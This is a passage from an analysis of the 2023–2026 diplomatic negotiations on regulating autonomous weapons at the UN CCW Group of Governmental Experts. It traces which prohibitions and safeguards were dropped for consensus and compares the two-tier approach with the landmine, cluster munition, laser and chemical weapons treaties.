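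The content of the proposals weakly suggests that governments valued the ICRC's general structure for their own reasons. Governments that were mainly following the ICRC would probably have copied its ban on targeting people, and most did not. France and Germany, for example, adopted the structure but with a much narrower prohibition. The ICRC's endorsement may still have made the structure more respectable.

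The ICRC's influence may have been greater at the General Assembly. Its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called for a treaty in October 2023, less than four weeks before the first vote. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, just before the GGE's last session (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, offers another explanation, that the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere has triggered a call for a treaty. This cannot explain how the demand began, because Pakistan called for a ban in 2013 and France and Germany proposed two tiers in 2021, both before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. War more plausibly explains the increase from 46 to 76 states in 2026. By then, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*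 (2026) was citing deployments in Ukraine as a reason to start negotiations.

War also made some governments less willing to support rules. Ukraine, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania abstained when the General Assembly voted in December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). A government that fears a Russian attack may think it needs autonomous weapons. The evidence from Gaza is less direct, because the reports mostly concern software that recommends targets, not weapons that attack on their own.

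Regional conferences better explain support from governments that had no earlier position. In 2023 and 2024, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria hosted meetings on autonomous weapons, and 144 states attended the one in Vienna. A small foreign ministry that had never studied the subject could receive a briefing and a declaration to endorse.

Eight of the 42 states, including the Dominican Republic, Lesotho, Malawi, Samoa and Uruguay, did not appear in the 2020 survey, so it records no earlier refusal that adding regulation could have overcome. But the conferences also spread the two-tier approach. CARICOM's 2023 declaration, for example, called for an instrument that "incorporates prohibitions and regulations".

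Careful wording explains much of the support at the General Assembly and probably helped in Geneva too. The 42 states repeated the open-ended word "instrument" from the GGE's mandate, so a government could join them before deciding whether it wanted a treaty.

Domestic politics may matter more than any of these for the European states that came to support rules. Belgium's parliament endorsed a ban in July 2018, and the Dutch parliament called for a binding instrument in May 2019. The next month, Finland's new government adopted a platform that sought to ban weapons based on artificial intelligence. Two successive German coalition agreements had promised to work towards a ban on weapons outside human control, while German officials declined to support treaty negotiations.

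These governments were under domestic pressure to support some kind of prohibition before they proposed two tiers. The regulated tier may have let them do so without giving up weapons they wanted to keep. If so, domestic pressure and the regulated tier each explain part of their support.

### What would isolate the effect of the structure?

The cleanest test would be to ask the same governments, at the same time, whether they would join a binding full ban and whether they would join a binding two-tier treaty. Any difference in their answers could then be attributed to the treaty's content. The General Assembly has never held such a pair of votes, and the CCW does not decide by vote.

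Governments' stated reasons are a second kind of evidence. The best example is France's 2024 submission, which makes a case for keeping the military benefits of autonomy. Bulgaria supported two tiers and a protocol in its submission that year, but its stated reasons were human control and compliance with IHL, not the drawbacks of a ban. A fuller test would need internal records showing that officials considered a ban, rejected it and accepted two tiers instead.

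Seven European states urged a two-tier approach in 2022. By 2025, six of them were ready to negotiate and the seventh held the chair, while none of the six sponsors of the US-led articles was ready to negotiate. Both groups had accepted two tiers, so the structure cannot explain the difference. They were divided by their willingness to consider binding law.

The European record is still consistent with the view that two tiers were necessary, though not sufficient, to win some governments' support. France is the strongest case because it first publicly rejected a ban and later supported a binding protocol. But France and its partners helped design the two-tier structure, and they may have proposed it because they were already willing to accept some rules. If so, the structure reflects what they already wanted and did not persuade them to support rules.

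The rolling text contained both prohibitions and regulations throughout September 2025 to August 2026, while the number of states ready to negotiate on it rose from 42 to more than 70. Because this structure did not change, it cannot explain why about 30 more governments joined during those months and not earlier. The approaching end of the GGE's mandate, the campaign's lobbying and the spread of autonomous weapons in Ukraine are more likely explanations.

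## What happened to the prohibitions as the Geneva text moved to consensus?

The GGE kept both tiers in the non-binding elements it adopted on 4 September 2026. To reach consensus, it dropped two of the four prohibitions in the December 2025 draft, along with several safeguards for weapons that would stay legal. The cuts were not enough to secure agreement to negotiate a treaty, which Russia blocked eleven weeks later at the Review Conference.

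### What the draft prohibited in December 2025

The rolling text began as a synthesis of governments' proposals, and the earliest version listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates from 26 November 2024. By December 2025, supporters of strict rules had already made concessions. In a United Nations transcript from the final session, Belgium later recalled that many delegations, including its own, had first asked for "meaningful human control" and had accepted "human judgment and control" as a compromise.

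The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 contained four prohibitions:

- using autonomous weapons that are unlawful by nature, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate
- using autonomous weapons if the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires
- attacking civilians or civilian objects with autonomous weapons
- manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

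These rules were modest from the start. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argued in January that they largely repeated existing IHL. It also renewed the organization's call for bans on weapons that target people and on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft asked states to ensure human control but did not make clear that a weapon without it was prohibited. The campaigners' central demand, human control, was therefore already in the regulated tier before the last round of negotiations began.

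### Two prohibitions disappear

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, deleted the rule on manufacture and transfer on 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, the chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, but that "should" might have weakened duties states already had. The chair left the subject to possible future negotiations.

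Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion that morning. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines did the same in the afternoon, as another United Nations transcript shows. Cuba said a majority had supported the paragraph, and New Zealand thought less prescriptive wording could have saved its main substance. Even India, a leading opponent of a treaty, wanted the text to address diversion, the risk that autonomous weapons end up with unintended users.

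This deletion narrowed the prohibited tier, which now mainly concerns use. A government that built an inherently indiscriminate weapon and sold it abroad would have broken the rule in the December draft at once, but under the adopted text the clear breach comes when somebody uses the weapon.

The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects was probably removed later, in the last day or so of the talks. When the chair presented the draft of 3 September, the manufacturing rule was the only deleted prohibition mentioned, and Peru still counted prohibitions in three paragraphs that afternoon. But at the preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil and the ICRC both said the final text no longer contained the ban, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC added that the ban had had broad support throughout the GGE's mandate.

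The rule on unpredictability was dropped even though it was hardly new. The December draft tied it to what IHL already requires, and Brazil described it as an obligation derived from existing law. So some governments were objecting to more than new duties. A written rule would have given critics a test to apply to particular weapons, such as one whose software keeps learning after launch, and that may have been reason enough to oppose it.

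Only the regulated tier still addresses whether people can understand an autonomous weapon. The set of elements requires that the weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", and the chair lists this among the measures for reducing risk. This is weaker than the December wording, which said states should ensure that commanders and operators actually understood the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. The chair changed it because understanding is difficult to guarantee.

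### The argument over human control

The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep autonomous weapons within the law. In the final week the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment", and the GGE adopted it in that order.

The United Nations transcript shows that governments on both sides thought this seemingly trivial change mattered. Israel had objected to the old phrase because readers might take it to require ongoing human control while the weapon was operating. Pakistan warned that "control" on its own might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway regarded the old phrase as a major concession already, and would consider the reversal only if the text made clear that humans must be able to act on their judgements as well as make them.

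Ireland offered wording to that effect, under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland, which supports treaty negotiations, pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway replied that the wording required somebody to be able to make a fresh judgement during an operation if the law called for one, but did not demand constant control.

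The adopted text recognises that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Sri Lanka had called the word "indirectly" a loophole, since an army could claim that programming a weapon before its mission was enough. The ICRC was less worried. In its view, IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. On that view, allowing indirect control does little harm as long as the text also sets concrete limits on those effects.

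### Limits on targets, area and mission changes

Those limits were challenged next. The draft that governments brought to the final session mentioned restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep them.

Governments disagreed about whether such measures should be required or only suggested. The chair proposed an opening line that Norway welcomed for making them neither mandatory nor optional. This was slightly weaker than the December draft, which had said only that states "should" take them. Israel wanted still weaker wording, saying that measures of control "can include, where appropriate" those on the list, and Australia would not support wording that required them in all circumstances. The ICRC argued that the measures were already general, because the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that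 making them optional would leave them meaningless.

The chair's compromise also dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Such a limit might require new approval after an armed drone has carried out three strikes. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked to restore the limit. China objected to the references to scale, duration and area, and suggested keeping only the reference to types of target. The December draft's restriction to military objects was also missing, and the ICRC tried and failed to restore a similar limit.

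The United States opposed a treaty, but it regarded three measures as always necessary: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its expected effects, and limiting harm to civilians. It also found the chair's draft too weak in one place, because the draft required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, not that they actually do so. But it wanted to require deactivation and intervention only "to the extent feasible". That phrase would have created an exception, although the United States could point out that the CCW's own protocols use the same concept.

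The United States, China and Israel objected to the clause requiring human approval of significant changes to a weapon's mission. It would have applied, for example, if a drone sent to destroy a radar started targeting trucks instead. On 4 September Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of the clause, but the following week France and Norway listed it among the elements missing from the adopted text. The GGE must have removed it in the hours before adoption.

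### Legal reviews

A legal review checks whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct such reviews and also check later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon chooses or attacks targets.

The GGE kept the first part and apparently strengthened its wording. On the last day of talks, Türkiye listed the paragraph on legal reviews among the clauses that used "must", according to the United Nations transcript. But Türkiye also insisted that each state would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires its parties to review new weapons. Türkiye is not a party, so on its reading the clause creates no new duty for it.

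The draft introduced this set of measures as steps that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had called for deleting that phrase so that a later treaty could turn the measures into legal obligations.

The GGE deleted the second part, on modified weapons. France and Ireland noted its absence, and the United States said the group needed more time on the topic. The deletion could leave a large gap for weapons that depend on software. For example, an army might review a drone once, then install an update that changes which vehicles it attacks.

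References to reliability, predictability and traceability disappeared at about the same time, on the last day. Supporters had gained these safeguards during 2026. The December draft does not use those terms, so Brazil overstated the loss when it complained that every earlier version of the rolling text had contained them. They were in the chair's draft of 5 June 2026, as Ireland recalled, and Peru and Chile still found them in the draft of 3 September.

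### Which tier lost more?

The table groups the main changes by form of dilution. Strictly speaking, "dilution" applies only to prohibitions, but governments weakened the regulated tier in much the same ways.

| Provision | Draft of December 2025 | Set of elements, September 2026 | Form of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited tier** | | | |
| Uses that IHL already forbids | Prohibited | General prohibitions remain | Restatement of existing law in both versions |
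| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Use prohibited | Ban deleted; effects must be understandable | Left to the regulated tier |
| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted | Narrower scope |
| **Regulated tier** | | | |
| Human control | "Human judgement and control" needed | "Control and human judgment" needed, directly or indirectly | Softer wording |
| Significant changes to the mission | Human intervention required | Deleted | Narrower scope |
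| Restriction to military objects | Recommended | Deleted | Narrower scope |
| Legal review of new weapons | "Should" | "Must", which Türkiye limits to existing obligations | Firmer verb, but a restatement |
| Legal review of modified weapons | "Should" | Deleted | Narrower scope |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Deleted | Narrower scope |

The regulated tier lost more provisions, and they were the ones most likely to change what armies do. The dropped rules on mission changes and software updates would have given engineers and commanders guidance that general IHL does not spell out. The prohibited tier lost fewer provisions, but they made up half of that tier, and almost any government that already accepts IHL could accept what remained.

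The ban on attacking civilians kept its full strength because every government was already bound by it. The prohibitions that were dropped either reached beyond the battlefield, to factories and exports, or applied a general principle to a specific feature of autonomous weapons.

### How governments read the result

According to the United Nations' record of a meeting in the week after adoption, France said the report confirmed the "double approach" of prohibitions and regulations, and Spain was pleased that a structure it had long favoured was now generally accepted. Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect the double approach at all. France may have been describing the text's structure and Cuba its content, since the adopted text does have two tiers but Cuba had wanted them to contain much more.

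Other supporters of a treaty expressed both praise and regret. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central to a future instrument. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. Norway said the acceptable level of autonomy still had to be decided. That is a serious gap in a text meant to distinguish prohibited weapons from permitted ones.

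Opponents of a treaty were generally happier. The United States praised the description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human control. India called the elements a strong and balanced foundation but warned against stigmatising new technology. Russia saw no case for new prohibitions. It also said that autonomous weapons had major advantages and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

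Türkiye said that the "must" clauses created no new duties and that accepting them did not mean it recognised them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Supporters of weak texts sometimes hope that repetition will turn them into law, but Türkiye had ruled that out, at least for itself, before the GGE adopted the report.

The ICRC called the report a missed opportunity because it mostly recalled general principles without turning them into guidance for the people who build and use these weapons. But it thought the report and the earlier drafts together were a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Many governments agreed, including some whose preferred clauses had just been deleted. They accepted the deletions as temporary in order to get to negotiations.

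### The Review Conference

The concessions did not achieve what those who made them had hoped. The GGE had recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue, so each party kept a veto over the next step.

In September governments had already set out very different plans for it. Brazil wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. New Zealand also favoured binding law, based on the two tiers. Norway wanted the negotiations to be able to produce non-binding guidelines as well. France could support a negotiating mandate but offered to work on any version that might win consensus. Germany spoke more vaguely of advancing work on "a meaningful instrument". France, Germany, Belgium and Singapore had circulated a paper listing the options, including simply continuing the existing talks.

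The United States asked for several years of further work, with more meetings, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply IHL to autonomous weapons. Britain wanted a new mandate that would preserve the September consensus. Peru, whose ambassador was to chair the relevant committee, wanted a mandate that was ambitious but balanced enough to attract broad support. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

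Panama questioned whether talks without a negotiating mandate were worth the money. It proposed that if the parties merely renewed the old mandate, the meetings should be limited to five days, half the annual total of the previous three years.

Halfway through the conference, which opened on 16 November, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Even if all 98 were parties to the CCW, 30 of the 128 parties would not have declared support. In September, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, but that figure measures something different, so the gap does not show that 22 governments changed their minds.

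Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push to negotiate a treaty within one year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian, says that an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate that would lead to binding law, but Russia objected. An all-night session did not change Russia's position, and the conference gave up shortly before five in the morning on 21 November.

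The parties instead accepted the mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reported that the GGE will keep drafting until 2028 and that the parties left the group to recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Since the GGE also works by consensus, any government that opposes a treaty can block that recommendation too.

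The two-tier approach survived the conference. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026) that the conference's Swiss president said the next phase would clarify which weapons should be prohibited under IHL and which could be regulated. The words "under IHL" may prove important, because a ban on targeting people would go beyond existing law and so would be hard to include if the prohibitions have to come from that law.

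Agreeing to the text did not make states willing to be bound by it. Türkiye had said so in advance, and the United States, Russia and Israel joined the September consensus but still opposed binding measures in November. The text's non-binding status was part of what these governments had agreed to. Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but was cautious for a different reason, arguing that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed outside it.

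### What caused the weakening?

The two-tier structure, the consensus rule and the resistance of a few military powers could each have weakened the text. Comparing successive drafts makes it possible to separate their effects, at least partly.

If the two-tier structure were mainly responsible, prohibitions should have moved into the regulated tier, and that tier should have grown or at least held steady. Some did move. Human control changed from a test for banning autonomous weapons to a condition for using them, and unpredictability became a matter of risk reduction. But the regulated tier also shrank, losing more provisions than the prohibited tier did. Governments that objected to the limits on mission changes wanted less regulation, rather than regulation in place of a ban.

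The two-tier structure may still have made the text easier to weaken. On 3 September the United States said that the draft dealt well with the need to identify prohibitions and develop a regulatory framework, and that its remaining concerns were about legal accuracy. A government could endorse two tiers in principle and spend the remaining hours contesting their contents. If the draft had proposed a full ban, that government would have had to oppose it openly. Its position would have been clearer, but the agreement would not have been stronger, because it would still have required consensus.

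The last two days provide better evidence about the effect of the consensus rule. On 3 September, Canada, France, South Korea, Bulgaria, Denmark and Finland said they could accept the draft as it stood, while Switzerland, Belgium, Brazil and Norway warned against weakening it further. The GGE still deleted the safeguards on reliability and mission changes, and probably the ban on unpredictable weapons. If a majority could have adopted the draft, the chair would have had little reason to make those cuts. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had already warned delegations in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

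However, a veto matters only if a delegation is willing to use it, and most delegations accepted a text they found disappointing rather than block it. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for the late changes, and some deletions match objections that military powers had made in open session. For example, the United States, China and Israel opposed the clause on mission changes, which was later deleted. The link between objections and outcomes is clearer still at the Review Conference, where Russia's objections stood in the way of a negotiating mandate that a large majority supported.

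The evidence against particular governments is weaker for September than for November. The chair moved the hardest paragraphs into informal talks on the evening of 3 September, and UNODA lists no formal session for the following morning. Nobody outside those talks can be sure who insisted on removing the ban on unpredictable weapons.

The military powers also disagreed among themselves. China preferred the original phrase "human judgment and control", which Israel opposed. Smaller states asked for softer wording too, sometimes for practical reasons. Singapore was thinking of air defence, and Denmark wanted to drop the limit on the number of engagements. Some of the softening would probably have happened in any forum that included governments with modern armed forces.

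Most likely, a few determined governments used the consensus rule to remove what they disliked, and the two-tier structure gave them a form of agreement they could accept once the content was weak enough. The consensus rule probably did the most to weaken the text, since the same objections would have mattered much less in a vote.

A majority of states could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW. They could then restore the bans on manufacture and on unpredictable weapons, and perhaps add one on targeting people, but Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join. South Africa wants a binding negotiation, but it warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere because it wanted states with different military capabilities to stay in one forum.

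## What happened when earlier weapons agreements mixed bans with restrictions?

Earlier weapons treaties used regulation in two ways. The treaty on chemical weapons regulates industry to enforce a ban, and nearly every state has joined it. The 1996 rules on landmines regulated the weapon itself, so armies could keep using it under conditions. The United States, Russia and China accepted those rules, but governments that wanted a ban had to write another treaty without those three countries.

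In an essay for the ICRC's law blog, Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists seven arms agreements that mix prohibitions with limits or duties. They include treaties on blinding lasers, landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons.

### Blinding lasers

The CCW's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of these weapons but not their development or production. When armies use other lasers, such as those that measure the distance to a tank, they must take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness, including training their troops. The ban does not cover accidental blinding by a lawful laser.

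According to Knowledge's encyclopedia article *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the negotiators thought banning all combat lasers was neither militarily feasible nor desirable on humanitarian grounds. For example, laser guidance can make a bomb more accurate, which may spare civilians.

The protocol's parties include the United States, Russia and China. Iran, North Korea and Syria remained outside it because they had not joined the CCW, according to UNODA's membership list.

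There is no well-documented case of an army using a blinding laser in battle since 1995, but the ban has not been seriously tested. Bruun argues that the CCW's outright prohibitions mainly cover weapons that states had shown no military interest in, such as blinding lasers. This is a slight overstatement, because in 1995 the US Army was still developing a laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising another. The Pentagon cancelled the American project that October, the month states adopted the protocol. Still, both countries gave up a minor weapon and kept the lasers that mattered more to them.

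### Landmines

Landmines allow the closest comparison between a two-tier agreement and a ban, because governments wrote one of each within two years.

In May 1996 the CCW parties agreed on Amended Protocol II. As UNODA summarises it, the protocol bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find. Other anti-personnel mines must self-destruct and self-deactivate, unless an army lays them in a fenced, marked and monitored area. An army could therefore keep a permanent minefield along a border or scatter short-lived mines across a battlefield.

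Campaigners wanted a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a history published on a politics blog, attributes the modest result in the CCW to the consensus rule, since the states that used mines most would not accept stricter limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 countries did.

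Under the Ottawa treaty, states may "never under any circumstances" use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, except for a small number kept for training in detection and clearance. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. These duties are the treaty's equivalent of a regulated tier, but they don't allow armies to lay mines.

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention has attracted more states than the two-tier Amended Protocol II. The convention has 162 parties and 35 states remain outside it, according to its Implementation Support Unit's *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon’s Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026). Amended Protocol II has just over 100 parties. Part of the gap may reflect the extra step of joining the CCW first. But the protocol covers several of the countries with the largest armies. Its parties include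 the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea, none of which has joined the ban.

For about two decades, the ban also seemed to influence states outside it. Abramson (2026) writes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States never joined, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. Yet it used them only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines.

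Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since weakened the mine ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. In December 2025 the US defence secretary also lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines.

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which does not allow a state to withdraw during an armed conflict. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines.

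The five states that left still belong to Amended Protocol II. Finland may now lay mines, but it has to fence and mark the minefields or use mines that destroy themselves. The weaker agreement therefore still sets a minimum standard for the states that left the stricter one.

A two-tier treaty might have kept all five states as members, but only by permitting border minefields, which were their reason for leaving. Their departure therefore does not show that a regulated tier would have protected more civilians. For years under the ban, these states went without anti-personnel mines that the protocol would have let them keep.

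### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode and remain on the ground, where they can kill people years later.

In 2006 the CCW parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway organised talks outside the convention. States adopted the resulting Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. It prohibits the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons, and requires states to clear contaminated land and help victims.

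The Convention on Cluster Munitions gained wider support without adding a regulated tier. Its definition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each one weighs more than four kilograms, detects a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Germany and Sweden could therefore join while keeping artillery shells that use sensors to find tanks. Another article lets members fight alongside allies that have not joined, which mattered to NATO countries. Both provisions narrowed the ban, so a treaty can be weakened even without a second tier.

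The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 member states, and another 12 have signed but not ratified it, according to the campaign group Mines Action Canada (2026). In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave. A paper for the 2026 review conference also acknowledges that new states are joining more slowly (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have largely complied with it. Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any member after joining, and 42 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared. Outside the convention, 18 countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to do so, including the United States, Russia and China. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

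The trade in cluster munitions also continues. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports that the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send them to Ukraine. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that the US State Department told Congress in August 2026 about a planned delivery of almost 50,000.

In 2011 the major military powers tried to bring cluster munitions back under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their draft protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Newer ones would have remained legal if they had at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism, or if no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets failed to explode. States could have delayed applying the safeguard rule for up to twelve years.

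The United States argued that the protocol would cover the countries holding 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stockpiles, which were outside the 2008 ban. It expected to give up more than two million of its own cluster munitions immediately. Opponents, including the ICRC and campaigners, replied that the protocol would give legal approval to weapons that many states had just outlawed. A government under pressure to join the ban could have chosen the easier treaty and claimed to have acted. Fifty states declared that they could not accept the text, which blocked it under the consensus rule.

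Nobody can be sure which side was right. Fewer than 70 states had joined the ban at the time, and 112 have now, but most of the newcomers had already signed it by 2011 and might have ratified it anyway. States outside the ban have no treaty limits specific to cluster munitions. The 2011 protocol could have set a minimum standard for them, as Amended Protocol II does for landmines, but the long delay and the exemption for newer weapons would have limited its value.

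### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are hard to ban because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. For example, factories use thiodiglycol to make some inks, but one more step turns it into mustard gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. Under the convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

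The regulated tier makes this ban easier to enforce. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists:

- Nerve agents such as sarin are on the strictest list. A state may keep only small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
- Thiodiglycol is on the middle list, for chemicals that industry uses in smaller quantities.
- Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and now goes into plastics, is on the list for chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

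Companies report their activities to their governments, which pass the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors then visit plants to check the declarations. Chlorine is not on any of the lists because it has so many everyday uses, but using it to poison people is still illegal.

By 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023.

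The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every member from using chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had attacked people with sarin and chlorine. Ukrinform (2026), the Ukrainian state news agency, reported that Ukraine urged the OPCW in November 2026 to identify those responsible for Russia's use of chemicals at the front. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but by 2025 no government had done so.

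### When regulation supports a ban and when it replaces one

If a government could obey every regulation in a treaty and still use the weapon that supporters of a ban wanted to abolish, regulation has replaced the ban for that weapon. Otherwise, regulation probably supports the ban, for example by making violations easier to detect. This is a better test than whether a treaty has two tiers, because these agreements all contain duties of some kind.

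| Agreement | Could a state obey it and still use the weapon? | Parties | United States, Russia and China | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol IV on lasers, 1995 | No, though other lasers may blind people by accident | 111 in March 2025 | All joined | No well-documented use in battle |
| Amended Protocol II on mines, 1996 | Yes, under conditions | Just over 100 | All joined | Mines still in use |
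| Ottawa treaty on mines, 1997 | No | 162 | None joined | Five withdrawals; use by Ukraine |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | No, apart from weapons outside its definition | 112 | None joined | One withdrawal; no confirmed use by a member |
| Draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions, 2011 | Yes, if the munition was new enough and had a safeguard | Never adopted | All supported it | None |
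| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No | 193 in 2025 | All joined | Declared stocks destroyed; use by Syria |

The same regulation can first take the place of a ban and later cover states that stay outside one. In 1996, states adopted Amended Protocol II instead of a ban because it was the most that the CCW could agree on. After the Ottawa treaty created a ban, the protocol became a fallback for states that did not join. The draft cluster munitions protocol met more resistance, partly because a ban already existed and the protocol could have drawn governments away from it.

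The two kinds of regulation also appeal to governments for different reasons. Amended Protocol II let a government keep a weapon. Chemical inspections give a government some assurance that its rivals are not secretly keeping one, which makes it safer to disarm. France argued for regulating autonomous weapons mainly for the first reason, since it wanted to preserve the military benefits of autonomy. The text that states adopted in Geneva in September 2026 lacks inspections, so it gives governments little assurance about their rivals.

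### Whether producers joined and whether there was another forum

The major powers joined all three agreements in the table that were negotiated by consensus, but neither of the two bans negotiated elsewhere. This is partly because the consensus rule let each power veto a text it disliked.

The chemical weapons talks show that consensus can still produce a far-reaching ban. The Conference on Disarmament, another consensus forum in Geneva, negotiated the treaty for more than a decade. In 1990, two years before the talks finished, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The powers with the largest arsenals had mostly decided that they could do without these weapons. Inspections probably made it easier to turn that decision into a treaty, but they were not needed to overcome a strong wish to keep them.

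Where the major military powers wanted to keep a weapon, supporters of a ban had to choose between a weak agreement with them and a strict one without them. With mines, they ended up with both. An Uppsala University (2026) article recommends negotiating on autonomous weapons as states did on cluster munitions, with a deadline, voting and a role for civil society. According to the article, the agreement would not bind the largest military powers at first, but its standard would be likely to spread.

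The record only partly supports that expectation. American restraint on mines suggests that a ban can influence a state that refuses to join. But Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine, and several states outside the 2008 convention are producing cluster munitions again. Such a norm may have the least influence on governments during war, when civilians most need its protection.

### What four cases cannot prove

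These four cases are a poor sample because they are prominent as a result of states concluding treaties on them. A fair test would also include the many weapons for which negotiators proposed rules and got none. The four cases cannot show whether two-tier proposals failed more or less often than bans.

In these agreements, the effect of a treaty's structure cannot be separated from the effect of the weapon's usefulness. Armies had little need for blinding lasers and had come to regard chemical weapons as a burden, but many still valued mines and cluster munitions. Usefulness could therefore explain both which states joined and how strict the rules were. Public revulsion also matters. After the horrors of the First World War, states agreed in 1925 not to use poison gas in war, so the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention built on an old taboo.

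The landmine agreements come closest to a controlled comparison because they covered the same weapon, but they differed in forum, decision rule and campaign. They show that an agreement combining bans with regulation does not always have more members than a ban alone. They cannot show how many states would have joined a two-tier landmine treaty if governments had negotiated it in Ottawa, by vote and under the same public pressure.

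### Bruun's lessons for a two-tier approach

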